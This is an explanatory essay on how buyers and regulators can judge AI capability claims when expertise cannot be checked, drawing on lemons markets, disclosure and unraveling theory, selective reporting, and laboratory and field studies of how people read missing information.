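# Unverifiable expertise and unpublished track records: how to judge claims about AI capability

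## Why do markets fail when buyers cannot check expertise?

A capability claim is a statement by a seller or developer about what an AI system can do or how well it does it. Vendors make these claims in sales brochures, and AI laboratories make them when they announce a model. Hospitals, investors and governments then rely on them to spend money or write rules. The seller or developer usually knows far more about the system than the people relying on the claim, and also chooses which test results to publish. Economists call this imbalance of knowledge asymmetric information. They have studied it since about 1970, mostly in markets for things like used cars, insurance and medical care. Much of what they learned also applies to people who sell forecasts, investment advice or AI systems, though some of it applies poorly.

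### What a buyer can find out, and when

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods. A buyer can judge a search good before paying for it, as with clothes in a shop, but has to use an experience good, such as wine, to learn how good it is. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Repairs are the usual example, since the owner of a repaired car can tell that it runs but not whether it needed the new part.

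There is evidence for this worry. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major surgical operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. An AI buyer can have the same problem. A company that pays for the most expensive model to sort its incoming mail sees that the mail gets sorted, but never learns whether a model at a tenth of the price would have done just as well.

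Products built on expertise range across this scale. A chatbot that anyone can open in a browser is close to a search good, at least for the tasks a buyer thinks to try. A stock tip resembles an experience good in that the buyer can see within weeks whether the share price rose, but the buyer is paying for the tipster's skill, and one rise is very weak evidence of skill. A ten-year forecast can be checked only long after the buyer has acted on it, so for most purposes it is a credence good.

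A hospital risk model, software that estimates which patients are likely to get worse, is harder to classify. Staff give extra care to the patients it flags, so when a flagged patient stays well, nobody can easily tell whether the alarm was false or the care prevented a crisis. Without a deliberate test, the hospital may use the software for years without learning whether its predictions are accurate. Investors and legislators also have to judge models that a laboratory has built and described but not released, without being able to use them.

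### Akerlof's lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) worked out what happens to a market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad used car, but the analysis applies equally well to forecasting services.

Suppose these services come in two grades. A good one is worth 100 a year to a buyer, and its seller will not supply it for less than 70. A bad one is worth 20, and its seller will supply it for anything above 10. If buyers could tell them apart, both grades would sell, and each sale of a good service would leave the buyer and seller better off by a combined 30.

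Now suppose buyers cannot tell good services from bad ones, and know only that half are good. A service picked at random is worth 60 on average, so buyers will offer at most 60. Sellers of good services need 70, so they leave. Buyers can work out that only bad services remain, and the price falls to 20. The good services are no longer sold, even though every good seller had a customer who would have paid more than 70 for a service they knew was good. Economists call this process adverse selection.

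The result depends heavily on the mix of good and bad services. If 70% are good, the average service is worth 76, so buyers offer 76 and good sellers stay. Good sellers earn 6 each, while bad sellers earn 66 each because buyers can't tell them apart. The break-even point is 62.5% good, where the average value is exactly 70. The market is not very stable, because a profit of 66 attracts more bad sellers. If it has 70 good sellers and 30 bad ones, it can absorb 12 more bad ones, but a 13th pulls the average below 70 and all 70 good sellers leave.

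When quality comes in many grades, the market can collapse entirely. In Akerlof's example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At a price *p*, owners offer only the cars worth less than *p* to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which buyers value at three quarters of *p*. Buyers therefore refuse every price, and no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away as well as what cheated customers lose.

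Hidden effort is a separate problem, which economists call moral hazard. A capable forecasting firm can spend 70 on fresh research or 10 on rewording last year's report, and customers who cannot see the difference will pay the same for either. Getting rid of incompetent sellers does nothing about this. An AI company with an excellent model can likewise skimp on testing before a release, or quietly serve customers a cheaper version, and evidence that the company can do good work would not reveal that it had stopped doing so.

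### From a claim to a track record

Good and bad sellers can both claim to be good. Farrell (1987) described cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication", and a forecasting firm's statement that its forecasts are good fits that description. If buyers believed the statement, they would pay up to 100, so a bad firm whose service costs 10 to supply would make it too. Buyers therefore learn nothing from the statement and keep offering 60.

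Cheap talk can still be informative, though. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different interests. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which range the truth falls in, and the ranges get wider as the two sides' interests diverge. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such talk can be credible but does not generally work. A vendor whose software reads only English notes has good reason to tell a hospital in Lisbon, since the vendor would also lose money on a failed installation. The claim "Ours is the best" is less credible because every vendor wants every buyer to believe it.

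Verifiable disclosure is a statement that a seller can withhold but cannot falsify, such as an audited set of results. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) studies markets where sellers choose which such facts to show. In the forecasting example, a good firm with an audited record can show it and charge close to 100, while a bad firm has no comparable record to show. Under some conditions, buyers can treat silence as bad news, reasoning known as unraveling. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk and verifiable disclosure at the two ends of a continuum, and most real capability claims probably fall between them. For example, a company can be sued over a false number in a share prospectus but rarely faces any consequences for an inflated adjective on its website.

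A claim is easier to verify when the seller has a track record, which is the full list of their past predictions, decisions or test results, including failures. Leaving out the failures can make the successes much weaker evidence. Suppose a tipster publishes ten correct calls on whether a share would rise or fall, and a buyer wants to know whether the tipster is skilled and right 70% of the time, or is just flipping a coin. If the tipster made only those ten calls, a perfect run is about 29 times as likely from a skilled tipster as from a coin-flipper, which is strong evidence of skill. But if the tipster made twenty calls and published only ten correct ones, the ratio drops to about 1.7, because a skilled tipster would have at least ten successes to publish 98% of the time and a coin-flipper would have them 59% of the time. After a hundred calls, both would almost certainly have ten successes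 to publish, so those successes would be almost no evidence of skill.

A seller's published results can all be true and still mislead a buyer who doesn't know the denominator, the total number of attempts, tests or products from which the seller drew those successes. Publishing true results because they are favourable is selective reporting, and checking each published result will not expose it. An audit therefore has to establish that the list is complete as well as accurate.

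The right denominator can also include other sellers' attempts. If a thousand people each guess ten coin flips, on average about one of them will get all ten right, and people will see that person's advertisement. Similarly, when an AI developer tries many versions of a model, or many ways of prompting it, and reports the best score, the denominator includes all of those attempts.

Even a complete track record is evidence only about the people or software version that produced it. It may be a poor guide to future performance if a firm loses its best analysts or a vendor updates its model.

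### Where AI fits the model badly

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) treat consumer AI as a market for lemons, arguing that users often cannot verify a system's quality before or after using it, and they built a laboratory market to study the effects. This seems too pessimistic for much of AI. Akerlof's buyers have to pay before they learn anything, but someone choosing a chatbot to draft letters or write small programs can try fifty of their own tasks on several rival systems in an afternoon, for little or no money, and keep the best.

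Business buyers can formally test a vendor's claims before buying. Wheeler's *Machine learning models and the market for lemons* describes a vendor who advertised the "most accurate" predictive models of population health. Wheeler, a consultant who also sells predictive models and so has a stake, calls the claim absurd because even the winner of an open competition has shown only that its model did best on that competition's data. Wheeler thinks most health systems had no way to compare the vendor's claim with a competitor's. He proposes that buyers give the vendor one year of their own records, ask for predictions about the next year, and score the predictions themselves. This test turns something close to a credence good into a search good.

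Wheeler also mentions an early-warning system for police forces that was priced at $900,000, although nobody had evaluated it. This fits poorly with the simple lemons model, which predicts that prices fall. The likely explanation is that buyers in Akerlof's model are right about the average quality of cars, even though they cannot judge any one car. Buyers who wrongly believe that 70% of forecasting services are good will pay 76 for a service worth 20, and will keep doing so until they discover their mistake. When a technology is new and highly praised, overpayment may be a more common failure than market collapse.

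Repeat business is the other big difference. Many AI companies sell by subscription, and customers can leave. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) analyses how the threat of losing future custom keeps sellers honest, and the forecasting example illustrates when this works. At a price of 76, a capable firm earns 6 a year by doing the research and 66 a year by faking it. If customers notice within a year and never come back, honesty pays for any firm that discounts future income at less than 10% a year. If the forecasts run for ten years and nobody notices until then, honesty pays only for a firm with a discount rate below about 1%, and few firms are that patient.

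In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) had 936 people trade as buyers and expert sellers under varying rules. Making sellers liable for fixing the buyer's problem made the market much more efficient, but letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. Earlier experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran had found that reputation did help with experience goods, whose quality buyers can judge after use. The 2011 result on reputation may apply less to AI, because buyers in that experiment knew only their own history with a seller, whereas users of AI systems complain in public, though only about failures that somebody has noticed.

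### Which claims stay hard to check

Rare failures are the clearest case of something buyers cannot check. Suppose one system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases and another once in 10,000. In a trial of 100 cases, the worse system would make no dangerous errors about 90% of the time and the better one about 99%, so the trial does little to distinguish them. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a buyer needs about 30,000 cases in a row without a dangerous error. The vendor may have that many cases across all its customers, but a single clinic does not.

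An AI agent's ability to do long tasks is hard to measure because each trial is expensive. If an agent succeeds at seven out of ten week-long projects, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Someone qualified also has to read through all ten projects, which often requires the same expertise the buyer hoped to avoid paying for.

In principle, a buyer can use Wheeler's method to check how a model performs on the buyer's private data, but this requires enough past records with known outcomes and permission to use them. A small hospital may have neither. Published results from elsewhere are a poor substitute because, as Wheeler says of his own field, a model that predicts reoffending accurately in Georgia will not necessarily do so in another state. For buyers with no data of their own, Wheeler suggests consulting outside experts and looking closely at the vendor's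 methods.

Some claims are also much broader than any test a buyer could run. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) discusses GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. The paper accepts a high score as support for the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It finds the score largely insufficient to show that the model has general reasoning ability, which some developers have claimed on that basis. A buyer who repeats the test and gets the same score still won't know whether the broader claim is true.

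When nobody outside the laboratory can use a model, outsiders cannot check even a narrow claim about it. They cannot try it on a few tasks of their own, and there are no customers who could leave if it disappoints. The laboratory holds both the results and the record of how many attempts produced them. A later public release does not fully settle the matter, because the version on sale may differ from the one announced.

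## When does silence about a track record mean a bad record?

Many sellers have not published a track record, and a buyer who cannot test their capability claims has to decide how much to hold that against them. Economists worked out around 1980 that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume a silent seller has the worst possible record. Those conditions rarely all hold, and when one of them fails, the right conclusion is often much milder.

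### The unraveling argument

Suppose there are equal numbers of forecasting firms at each quality grade from 1 to 5. Each firm has an audited record that proves its grade, which it can publish or withhold but cannot alter. Buyers pay each firm an amount equal to the grade they expect it to have, so a firm that proves its grade is 4 receives 4.

If no firm published, buyers would pay every firm the average, which is 3. Firms of grades 4 and 5 would earn more by publishing, so they publish. Buyers then know that a silent firm is a 1, 2 or 3, and pay it 2. Now the 3s gain by publishing, which leaves the 1s and 2s with an average of 1.5, so the 2s publish as well. The unraveling is complete when only the 1s remain, since they get 1 whether they publish or not.

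Firms of different grades can never stay silent together, because buyers would pay them all the group's average and the best firm would gain by publishing. The result therefore holds even if firms do not go through these rounds one by one. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a more general version by comparing averages. Any seller can get its true worth by disclosing everything, so no seller accepts less. Since no seller gets less, and buyers who reason correctly do not overpay on average, no seller can get more either.

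*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) traces the result to Viscusi (1978), Grossman and Hart (1980), Grossman (1981) and Milgrom. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that it applies even to a monopolist, and to vague statements as well as silence. Suppose a seller knows how many apples are in a box that can hold 100, and cannot lie about the number. If the seller says the box contains "at least six", buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a vendor that advertises accuracy "above 80%" probably did not measure 90%.

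Milgrom also considers a seller with many results and a buyer who can take in only a few. The seller shows its best results, and the buyer assumes none of the others is better than the worst one shown. Suppose a vendor has run ten independent tests, each equally likely to produce any score from 0 to 100, and shows its top three scores: 90, 85 and 80. If the buyer knows there were ten tests, they can work out that the other seven scores average about 40, which puts the vendor's overall average near 54. Otherwise, the buyer might take the average to be 85.

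Unraveling depends on several assumptions:

- The seller has evidence of its own quality.
- Buyers know that the seller has this evidence.
- Disclosure is free, and the seller cannot falsify what it discloses.
- Every seller wants buyers to think its quality is higher. (An AI developer worried about regulation might not.)
- Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.

In practice, many sellers of decent quality say nothing. Jin and colleagues mention restaurants that did not post their hygiene grades until they had to, and universities that publicised only the rankings in which they did well. One reason is that buyers are too generous towards silent sellers, as people were in Jin and colleagues' laboratory experiments. But sellers can have innocent reasons for silence even when buyers reason perfectly.

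### When publishing is costly

Publishing a record can be expensive because the seller may have to pay an auditor or reveal something useful to competitors. Robert Verrecchia added such a cost to the theory in 1983, and Smith sets out the resulting condition in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, buyers again pay what they expect quality to be, and publishing costs *c*. Let *T* be the quality at which a seller is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. That seller earns *T* − *c* by publishing. Silent sellers are spread evenly between 0 and *T*, so buyers pay each of them *T*/2. Setting the two equal gives *T* = 2*c*, so only sellers with quality above 2*c* publish.

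If publishing costs 0.1, the worst 20% of sellers stay silent and buyers pay them 0.1. If it costs 0.3, the worst 60% stay silent, including some that are better than average, and buyers pay them 0.3. Once the cost reaches 0.5, even the best seller gains nothing by publishing, so buyers pay everyone 0.5 and learn nothing from silence.

*c* measures the cost of an audit relative to what a good record is worth. If the best record would bring in $1 million a year more than the worst, an audit that costs $50,000 a year gives a *c* of 0.05, and only the bottom tenth of sellers should decline it. For a small investment newsletter, the difference might be $20,000 a year. A $10,000 audit would then give a *c* of 0.5, and buyers should not hold the lack of an audit against any seller.

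Silence is also weaker evidence of a bad record when the record would prove little. Sellers disclose more readily when their information is more precise, another result of Verrecchia's that Richarson (2001) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure*. Suppose a short record is so noisy that the best results would raise buyers' estimate of quality only to 0.7, and the worst would lower it only to 0.3. At a disclosure cost of 0.1, half of all sellers would stay silent, compared with 20% when the record proves quality exactly. Withholding ten scored predictions is therefore less suspicious than withholding a thousand.

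A fixed cost of disclosure keeps only the weaker sellers silent, but some harms from disclosure fall mainly on the best. A forecaster with an outstanding record may attract imitators by publishing it. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which very good news provokes another party to do something that harms the firm, and in some equilibria the firm discloses only moderate news. Hotz and Xiao found that high-quality firms may stay silent even when disclosure is free, if well-informed customers would compare prices more closely and force all competing firms to lower their prices.

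Sellers as a group also have a reason to prefer secrecy. In the uniform example, they receive 0.5 on average whatever they disclose, so any money they spend on disclosure is a loss. If disclosure costs 0.1 and 80% of sellers publish, the loss averages 0.08 per seller. Smith points out that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Such a commitment may leave buyers worse off.

### When the seller may have nothing to publish

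Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect their firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors do not know whether the manager has any information to release. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea. A manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news, because managers with no news cannot prove that they have none.

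Suppose each seller has evidence of its quality with probability *p*, and disclosure is free. Two groups stay silent. Sellers without evidence make up 1 − *p* of the market and have an average quality of 1/2. Sellers with evidence of a quality below *T* make up *pT* of the market and have an average quality of *T*/2. Publishing would earn a seller at the threshold exactly *T*, so *T* has to equal the average quality of all silent sellers:

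*T* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pT*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pT*]

The solution is *T* = *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the square root of 1 − *p*. The share of all sellers who stay silent is *s*, and the share of silent sellers who are hiding a record is 1 − *s*.

| Chance that a seller has evidence | Threshold, and price of a silent seller | Share of all sellers who are silent | Share of silent sellers hiding a record |
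|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When 75% of sellers have evidence of their quality, those who have it publish if their quality is above one third, and a silent seller is as likely to have no record as to be hiding one. At 99%, the result is close to full unraveling, but one silent seller in ten still has no record and may be excellent. When disclosure instead has a fixed cost, every silent seller is worse than every seller that publishes.

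Buyers therefore need to estimate how likely the seller is to have the evidence. An AI developer that announces a new language model has almost certainly run the standard question-and-answer tests on it, because they are cheap and the developer needs them for its own work. A small company selling hospital software may never have measured whether patients do better when staff use it. Its silence is therefore weaker evidence of a bad result than the AI developer's would be, though the hospital still has no reason to think the software helps.

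Sellers sometimes reveal later that they had been withholding information. Jung and Kwon describe investors who learn bad news from another source, and management then releases information showing that things are not as bad as people feared. Investors can infer that management already had this information and withheld it. Similarly, an AI vendor that answers a critical news story with year-old test results evidently had those results all along.

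Penalties for withholding evidence may not make sellers disclose more. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, analyses a seller that owes buyers damages if they discover it withheld an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages are larger or when it is more likely to be caught, probably because buyers will pay a silent seller more if they expect compensation when the asset disappoints.

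### Sellers who choose not to know

A seller may lack evidence because it chose not to collect any. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984; journal version 1985) studied sellers who decide whether to test their own products. As Jin and colleagues summarise it, a seller may avoid obtaining data so that nobody can demand it later.

Whether this works depends on what buyers can observe. Suppose sellers don't know their own quality, which is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a test would reveal it. If buyers can see that a seller hasn't taken the test, they pay it 0.5. A seller that tests and publishes the result also gets 0.5 on average, minus the cost of the test, so it has no reason to test.

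If testing is secret, a seller can test, publish any result above 0.5, and otherwise claim that it never tested. As long as buyers believe such claims, this earns an average of 0.625 before the cost of the test. Every seller would do it if the test cost less than 0.125, so buyers should not believe a seller who claims not to have run a test that cheap. When the test costs between 0.125 and 0.5, two trades with the same costs could settle into opposite customs. If buyers assume that silent sellers never tested, no seller finds the test worth its price. If buyers assume that silent sellers have the worst quality, every seller tests and publishes.

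This example also shows how a disclosure law can discourage testing. If sellers obey a law that requires them to publish every test they run, buyers know that a silent seller has not tested. Buyers pay a silent seller 0.5, and sellers stop testing.

Most forecasters would find it hard to claim convincingly that they don't know their own track record. Someone who has published dated, specific predictions for ten years can score them in a few days, and so can a critic. The claim is more believable from an AI company that would need an expensive clinical trial to learn whether its product works.

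Sellers who test their products can often choose which test to use. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, model this choice and conclude that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. Such a certificate proves that a product met the standard but doesn't show how far it exceeded it.

### Good sellers who keep quiet

A seller with a good result may withhold it because publishing now would make silence about a bad result next year harder to explain. Jin and colleagues attribute this explanation to a 2011 paper by Michael Grubb. The table above allows a rough estimate of the loss. If buyers think there is a 50% chance that a firm keeps score, they pay 0.41 when it is silent. Once it has published a result, they are 99% sure that it keeps score and will pay only 0.09 if it goes silent. A firm whose result this year is 0.45 gains 0.04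 by publishing. If next year's result could fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the firm then loses about 0.08 on average, because it can no longer fall back on 0.41 after a bad year. The expected loss is larger than the gain, so the firm may well prefer never to start publishing.

Listed companies face this problem with guidance, the forecasts they publish of their own earnings. *No Reliance on Guidance* (Aghamolla, Corona and Zheng, 2019) cites several studies which found that investors react very badly, on average, when a company stops issuing guidance. Stopping is more suspicious than never starting, because investors know that the company used to make forecasts and probably still could.

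Other sellers keep quiet because buyers already think highly of them. Nick Feltovich, Rick Harbaugh and Ted To developed the theory of this behaviour, called countersignalling, in 2002. Suppose strong, middling and weak AI vendors are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a buyer, and any vendor except a weak one can get a free certificate of basic competence. Buyers also hear what other customers think. They always hear good things about strong vendors and bad things about weak ones, but they hear good things about middling vendors only 40% of the time.

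Now suppose only middling vendors get the certificate. Buyers then pay 2 to a vendor with one. They pay 3 to a vendor without one if they hear good things about it, and 1 if they hear bad things. A middling vendor that dropped its certificate would get 1.8 on average, so it keeps it. A strong vendor gets 3 without the certificate and would get only 2 with it, because buyers would assume the vendor was middling.

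The strong vendor stays silent here because the certificate cannot distinguish it from a middling vendor. A full track record that proved its strength would also earn it 3, so it would have no reason to hide the record. Countersignalling therefore explains a missing certificate or boast better than it explains a missing track record.

There is some evidence of this pattern in company guidance. Aghamolla and colleagues sorted companies' annual results from 1995 to 2010 into 20 groups by return on assets, a measure of profitability. Companies in the middle groups issued guidance most often, and the least and most profitable companies did so less often. Google's founders announced in 2004 that they did not plan to give earnings guidance, and successful companies such as Costco and Coca-Cola stopped giving it.

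In the paper's model, better managers earn higher profits and also forecast them more accurately. Weak managers avoid forecasting because large errors would expose them. Middling managers forecast to distinguish themselves from weak ones, while strong managers rely on their profits to show their ability. The model produces this pattern only under certain conditions, such as when weak managers are common and forecast much less accurately than middling ones. The data are consistent with the model but do not test it, and very profitable companies may have other reasons for not issuing guidance.

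In this model, strong managers can safely stay silent because every listed company has to publish its earnings soon afterwards. Few sellers of expertise have to disclose their results this way. An AI company may not need to publish test scores if anyone can try its model. A laboratory that has described a model without releasing it cannot give the same reason for silence, and neither can an unknown forecaster.

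### How far belief should fall

A buyer usually doesn't know the costs and probabilities in these models. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, requires only three numbers: how likely the buyer thought the seller was to be skilled before noticing the silence, how often skilled sellers stay silent, and how often unskilled ones do.

Suppose 40 of 100 forecasters are skilled, and that 30% of the skilled and 90% of the unskilled publish no record. Then 12 skilled and 54 unskilled forecasters are silent. The probability that a silent forecaster is skilled is 12 out of 66, or 18%, compared with 40% for all forecasters.

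Now suppose forecasters customarily keep their records private, and 85% of skilled forecasters and 95% of unskilled ones publish nothing. The silent group consists of 34 skilled and 57 unskilled forecasters, so a silent forecaster has a 37% chance of being skilled. That is close to the original 40% because nearly all forecasters are silent, whether or not they are skilled.

Dye's theory gives a silent seller a 20% chance of being skilled, close to the 18% figure, if 75% of sellers have evidence and "skilled" means the top 40% of quality. Under those assumptions, the only skilled sellers who stay silent are the 25% who have no evidence, while about 67% of unskilled sellers stay silent.

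The silence rate among skilled sellers is more important to estimate than the rate among unskilled ones, because it limits how far silence can lower a buyer's belief that a seller is skilled. If half of skilled sellers stay silent, silence cannot lower that belief from 40% to below 25%, even if every unskilled seller is silent. Buyers can roughly estimate the rate by taking sellers whose skill they have confirmed in some other way and counting how many publish full records.

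A buyer can also learn more from silence by removing the innocent reasons for it, for instance by offering to pay for an audit and keep the results confidential. Suppose that, in the trade where secrecy is customary, 20% of the silent skilled forecasters and 70% of the silent unskilled ones would refuse. A refusal would then lower the probability that a silent forecaster is skilled from 37% to about 15%.

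## Do buyers draw the right conclusion from missing information?

Unraveling works only if buyers treat silence as bad news. In laboratory experiments, buyers on average are suspicious of silence but not enough, and sellers with mediocre results profit from this. Evidence from real markets mostly agrees, though it is harder to interpret. Buyers who have all the information they need can also make the mistake of not using a good product.

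### The secret number game

Jin and colleagues tested unraveling on 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired people at random and drew a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. One member of the pair, the sender, saw the number and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, and senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed. Everyone knew these rules, so a receiver who got no report knew the sender had seen a number and chosen to hide it.

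In theory, senders should report every number except 1, and receivers should guess 1 when a sender reports nothing. In practice, senders reported 11.0% of 1s, 44.5% of 2s, over 80% of 3s and over 90% of 4s and 5s. Because senders hid many 2s and some higher numbers, a guess of 1 would have been too low on average, but receivers guessed too high. The table gives their average guess when the sender reported nothing, followed by the true average of the hidden numbers.

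| Group | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 31–45 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.33 (true 1.81) | 2.18 (true 1.59) | 2.24 (true 1.73) |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.46 (true 1.88) | 2.09 (true 1.67) | 2.28 (true 1.80) |
| Feedback every round, changing roles | 2.19 (true 1.90) | 1.50 (true 1.46) | 1.90 (true 1.68) |

A receiver who ignored the silence completely would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. Without feedback, receivers' guesses were on average about 60% of the way from 3 to the right answer, but Jin and colleagues estimated that most individuals were either almost completely naive or hardly naive at all.

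Senders in fixed roles predicted that receivers would guess 2.27 after silence, and receivers guessed 2.24, so a sender with a 2 was right to hide it. Receivers without feedback thought that senders reported about 27% of 2s, when they actually reported about 42%. They underestimated the reporting of 3s as well, and so believed that silence hid more 2s and 3s than it did. Even people who had played both roles and hidden low numbers themselves guessed too high when someone else stayed silent.

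Raising the stakes made no statistically significant difference either. In one extra decision worth ten times as much, receivers fell 9% short of the best payoff they could have expected, compared with about 10% before. In a version with ten numbers, 84 new subjects' guesses after silence were also too high, averaging 3.42 when the true average was 2.62.

Direct feedback did improve receivers' guesses. Receivers in one group learned the true number and their own payoff after every round, and by the last 15 rounds their guesses were almost exactly right. Their senders also reported more 2s. Receivers in the group with fixed roles and no feedback did not improve significantly.

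After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed everyone in the two changing-role groups how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number. Participants could calculate the average hidden number exactly from this, yet guesses did not change significantly over five more rounds. Five rounds is a short test, but the result suggests that publishing statistics on how often vendors hide bad results might do little to make individual buyers more sceptical.

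Competition between buyers may help. Jin and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment by Robert Forsythe, Mark Isaac and Thomas Palfrey, in which several buyers bid for an item whose seller could stay silent about its quality. Both prices and quality did unravel. Many AI purchases look more like the secret number game, with one buyer reading one vendor's brochure.

### Films, salad dressing and business schools

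Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but sometimes they withhold one. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withheld films earned 10–30% more at the US box office than similar films shown to critics. A follow-up, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, describes how the comparison adjusts for critics' eventual scores, advertising, production budget, number of cinemas and other factors. The withheld films were mostly bad, with an average critics' score of 30 out of 100.

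Withholding a film from critics before its release raised its revenue, which should not have happened if audiences had inferred that the film was likely to be poor. Viewers also rated withheld films about half a point lower out of ten than comparable films that critics had seen in advance, which suggests that they had expected something better. The extra revenue was smaller outside the United States, especially in Mexico, where films typically opened after American reviews were available.

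Withholding films from critics may not have caused the extra revenue, because studios chose which films to withhold. They may have picked bad films with unusually good trailers. Brown and colleagues argue against this explanation because withheld films with especially large marketing budgets earned less, not more. From 2000 to 2005, studios withheld 43 of 778 films, and the extra revenue was not statistically significant. From 2006 to 2009, they withheld 93 of 525, and those films earned about 35% more on their opening weekend than the comparison predicts. Studios may have learned that audiences were easy to fool, though the earlier sample of 43 films is small.

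Brown and colleagues acknowledge that many filmgoers probably didn't know that a film had no reviews. Failing to notice missing information is different from drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Players in the secret number game couldn't miss a blank screen, but a buyer who reads a vendor's list of twelve good test results may never think of a thirteenth test that the vendor left out.

*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compares supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after a US law required nutrition labels on most food. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not. This is roughly what unraveling predicts, but the unraveling was incomplete, and the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content. Once the law required labels, sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly.

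The fall shows that missing labels had concealed something shoppers cared about, but it does not by itself show that shoppers were too trusting. Suppose half of the unlabelled dressings had 10 grams of fat per serving and half had 20. Shoppers who correctly assumed an average of 15 would still buy less of the fattier kind after seeing the labels. A fall in sales of all the previously unlabelled dressings combined would be better evidence that shoppers had been too trusting.

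Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, checked whether 240 US business schools mentioned a ranking on their websites, where disclosure costs almost nothing. Only about 9% of schools in the *U.S. News & World Report* top ten did, compared with 40% of those ranked 11–25, 88% of those ranked 26–50, 76% of those ranked 51–75, and about two thirds of those ranked lower or unranked. This pattern fits countersignalling, and an applicant who took a missing ranking as a bad sign would have misjudged most of the top ten.

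Luca and Smith found that 72% of the schools that did mention rankings left out informative details, for instance by describing 20th place as "top 20" or quoting an old ranking without the current one. Schools also chose flattering sources. The Princeton Review publishes an unranked list of good business schools, and none of the top 50 schools mentioned being on it, while 30% of the unranked schools did.

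If applicants read "top 20" as 20th, as Grossman's theory predicts, the school would gain nothing from the vague wording. The wording's popularity suggests that schools expect applicants to assume a better rank. But Luca and Smith recorded only what schools published, so their study cannot show whether applicants were misled.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Erlei and colleagues studied how people choose AI systems when some of the systems are bad. They recruited 330 people online, each of whom made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins for every correct answer.

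Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%. Each system had an accuracy score, representing its performance on a test, and a data-quality score, representing how well it would work on new cases. Good systems scored high on both. Bad systems always had low data-quality scores, but a third of them had high accuracy scores, like a product that does well on a benchmark but fails in use. So a low accuracy score always meant a bad system, while a high one could mean either.

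Some groups saw no scores and others saw only the accuracy scores, which Erlei and colleagues call partial disclosure. Within each arrangement, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. The researchers did not tell participants how many, and they replaced the systems after every decision so that nobody could find a good one and keep using it. A final group of 30 people saw both scores, and nine of their ten systems were bad.

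Erlei and colleagues compared these choices with those of someone who uses Bayes' rule and wants to earn as much as possible. With six bad systems, for example, four good ones and two bad ones have a high accuracy score. A high-scoring system is therefore good two times out of three, and will be right 65% of the time. The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a high-scoring system is right |
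|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Someone with that level of skill should always delegate when three systems are bad. When six are bad, they should delegate only if they can see the accuracy scores, and when nine are bad, only if they can see both scores.

Participants delegated less when more of the systems were bad, but they didn't cut back nearly enough. In the groups that saw no scores or only accuracy scores, they delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates hardly improved, even though they learned after every decision whether the answer was right.

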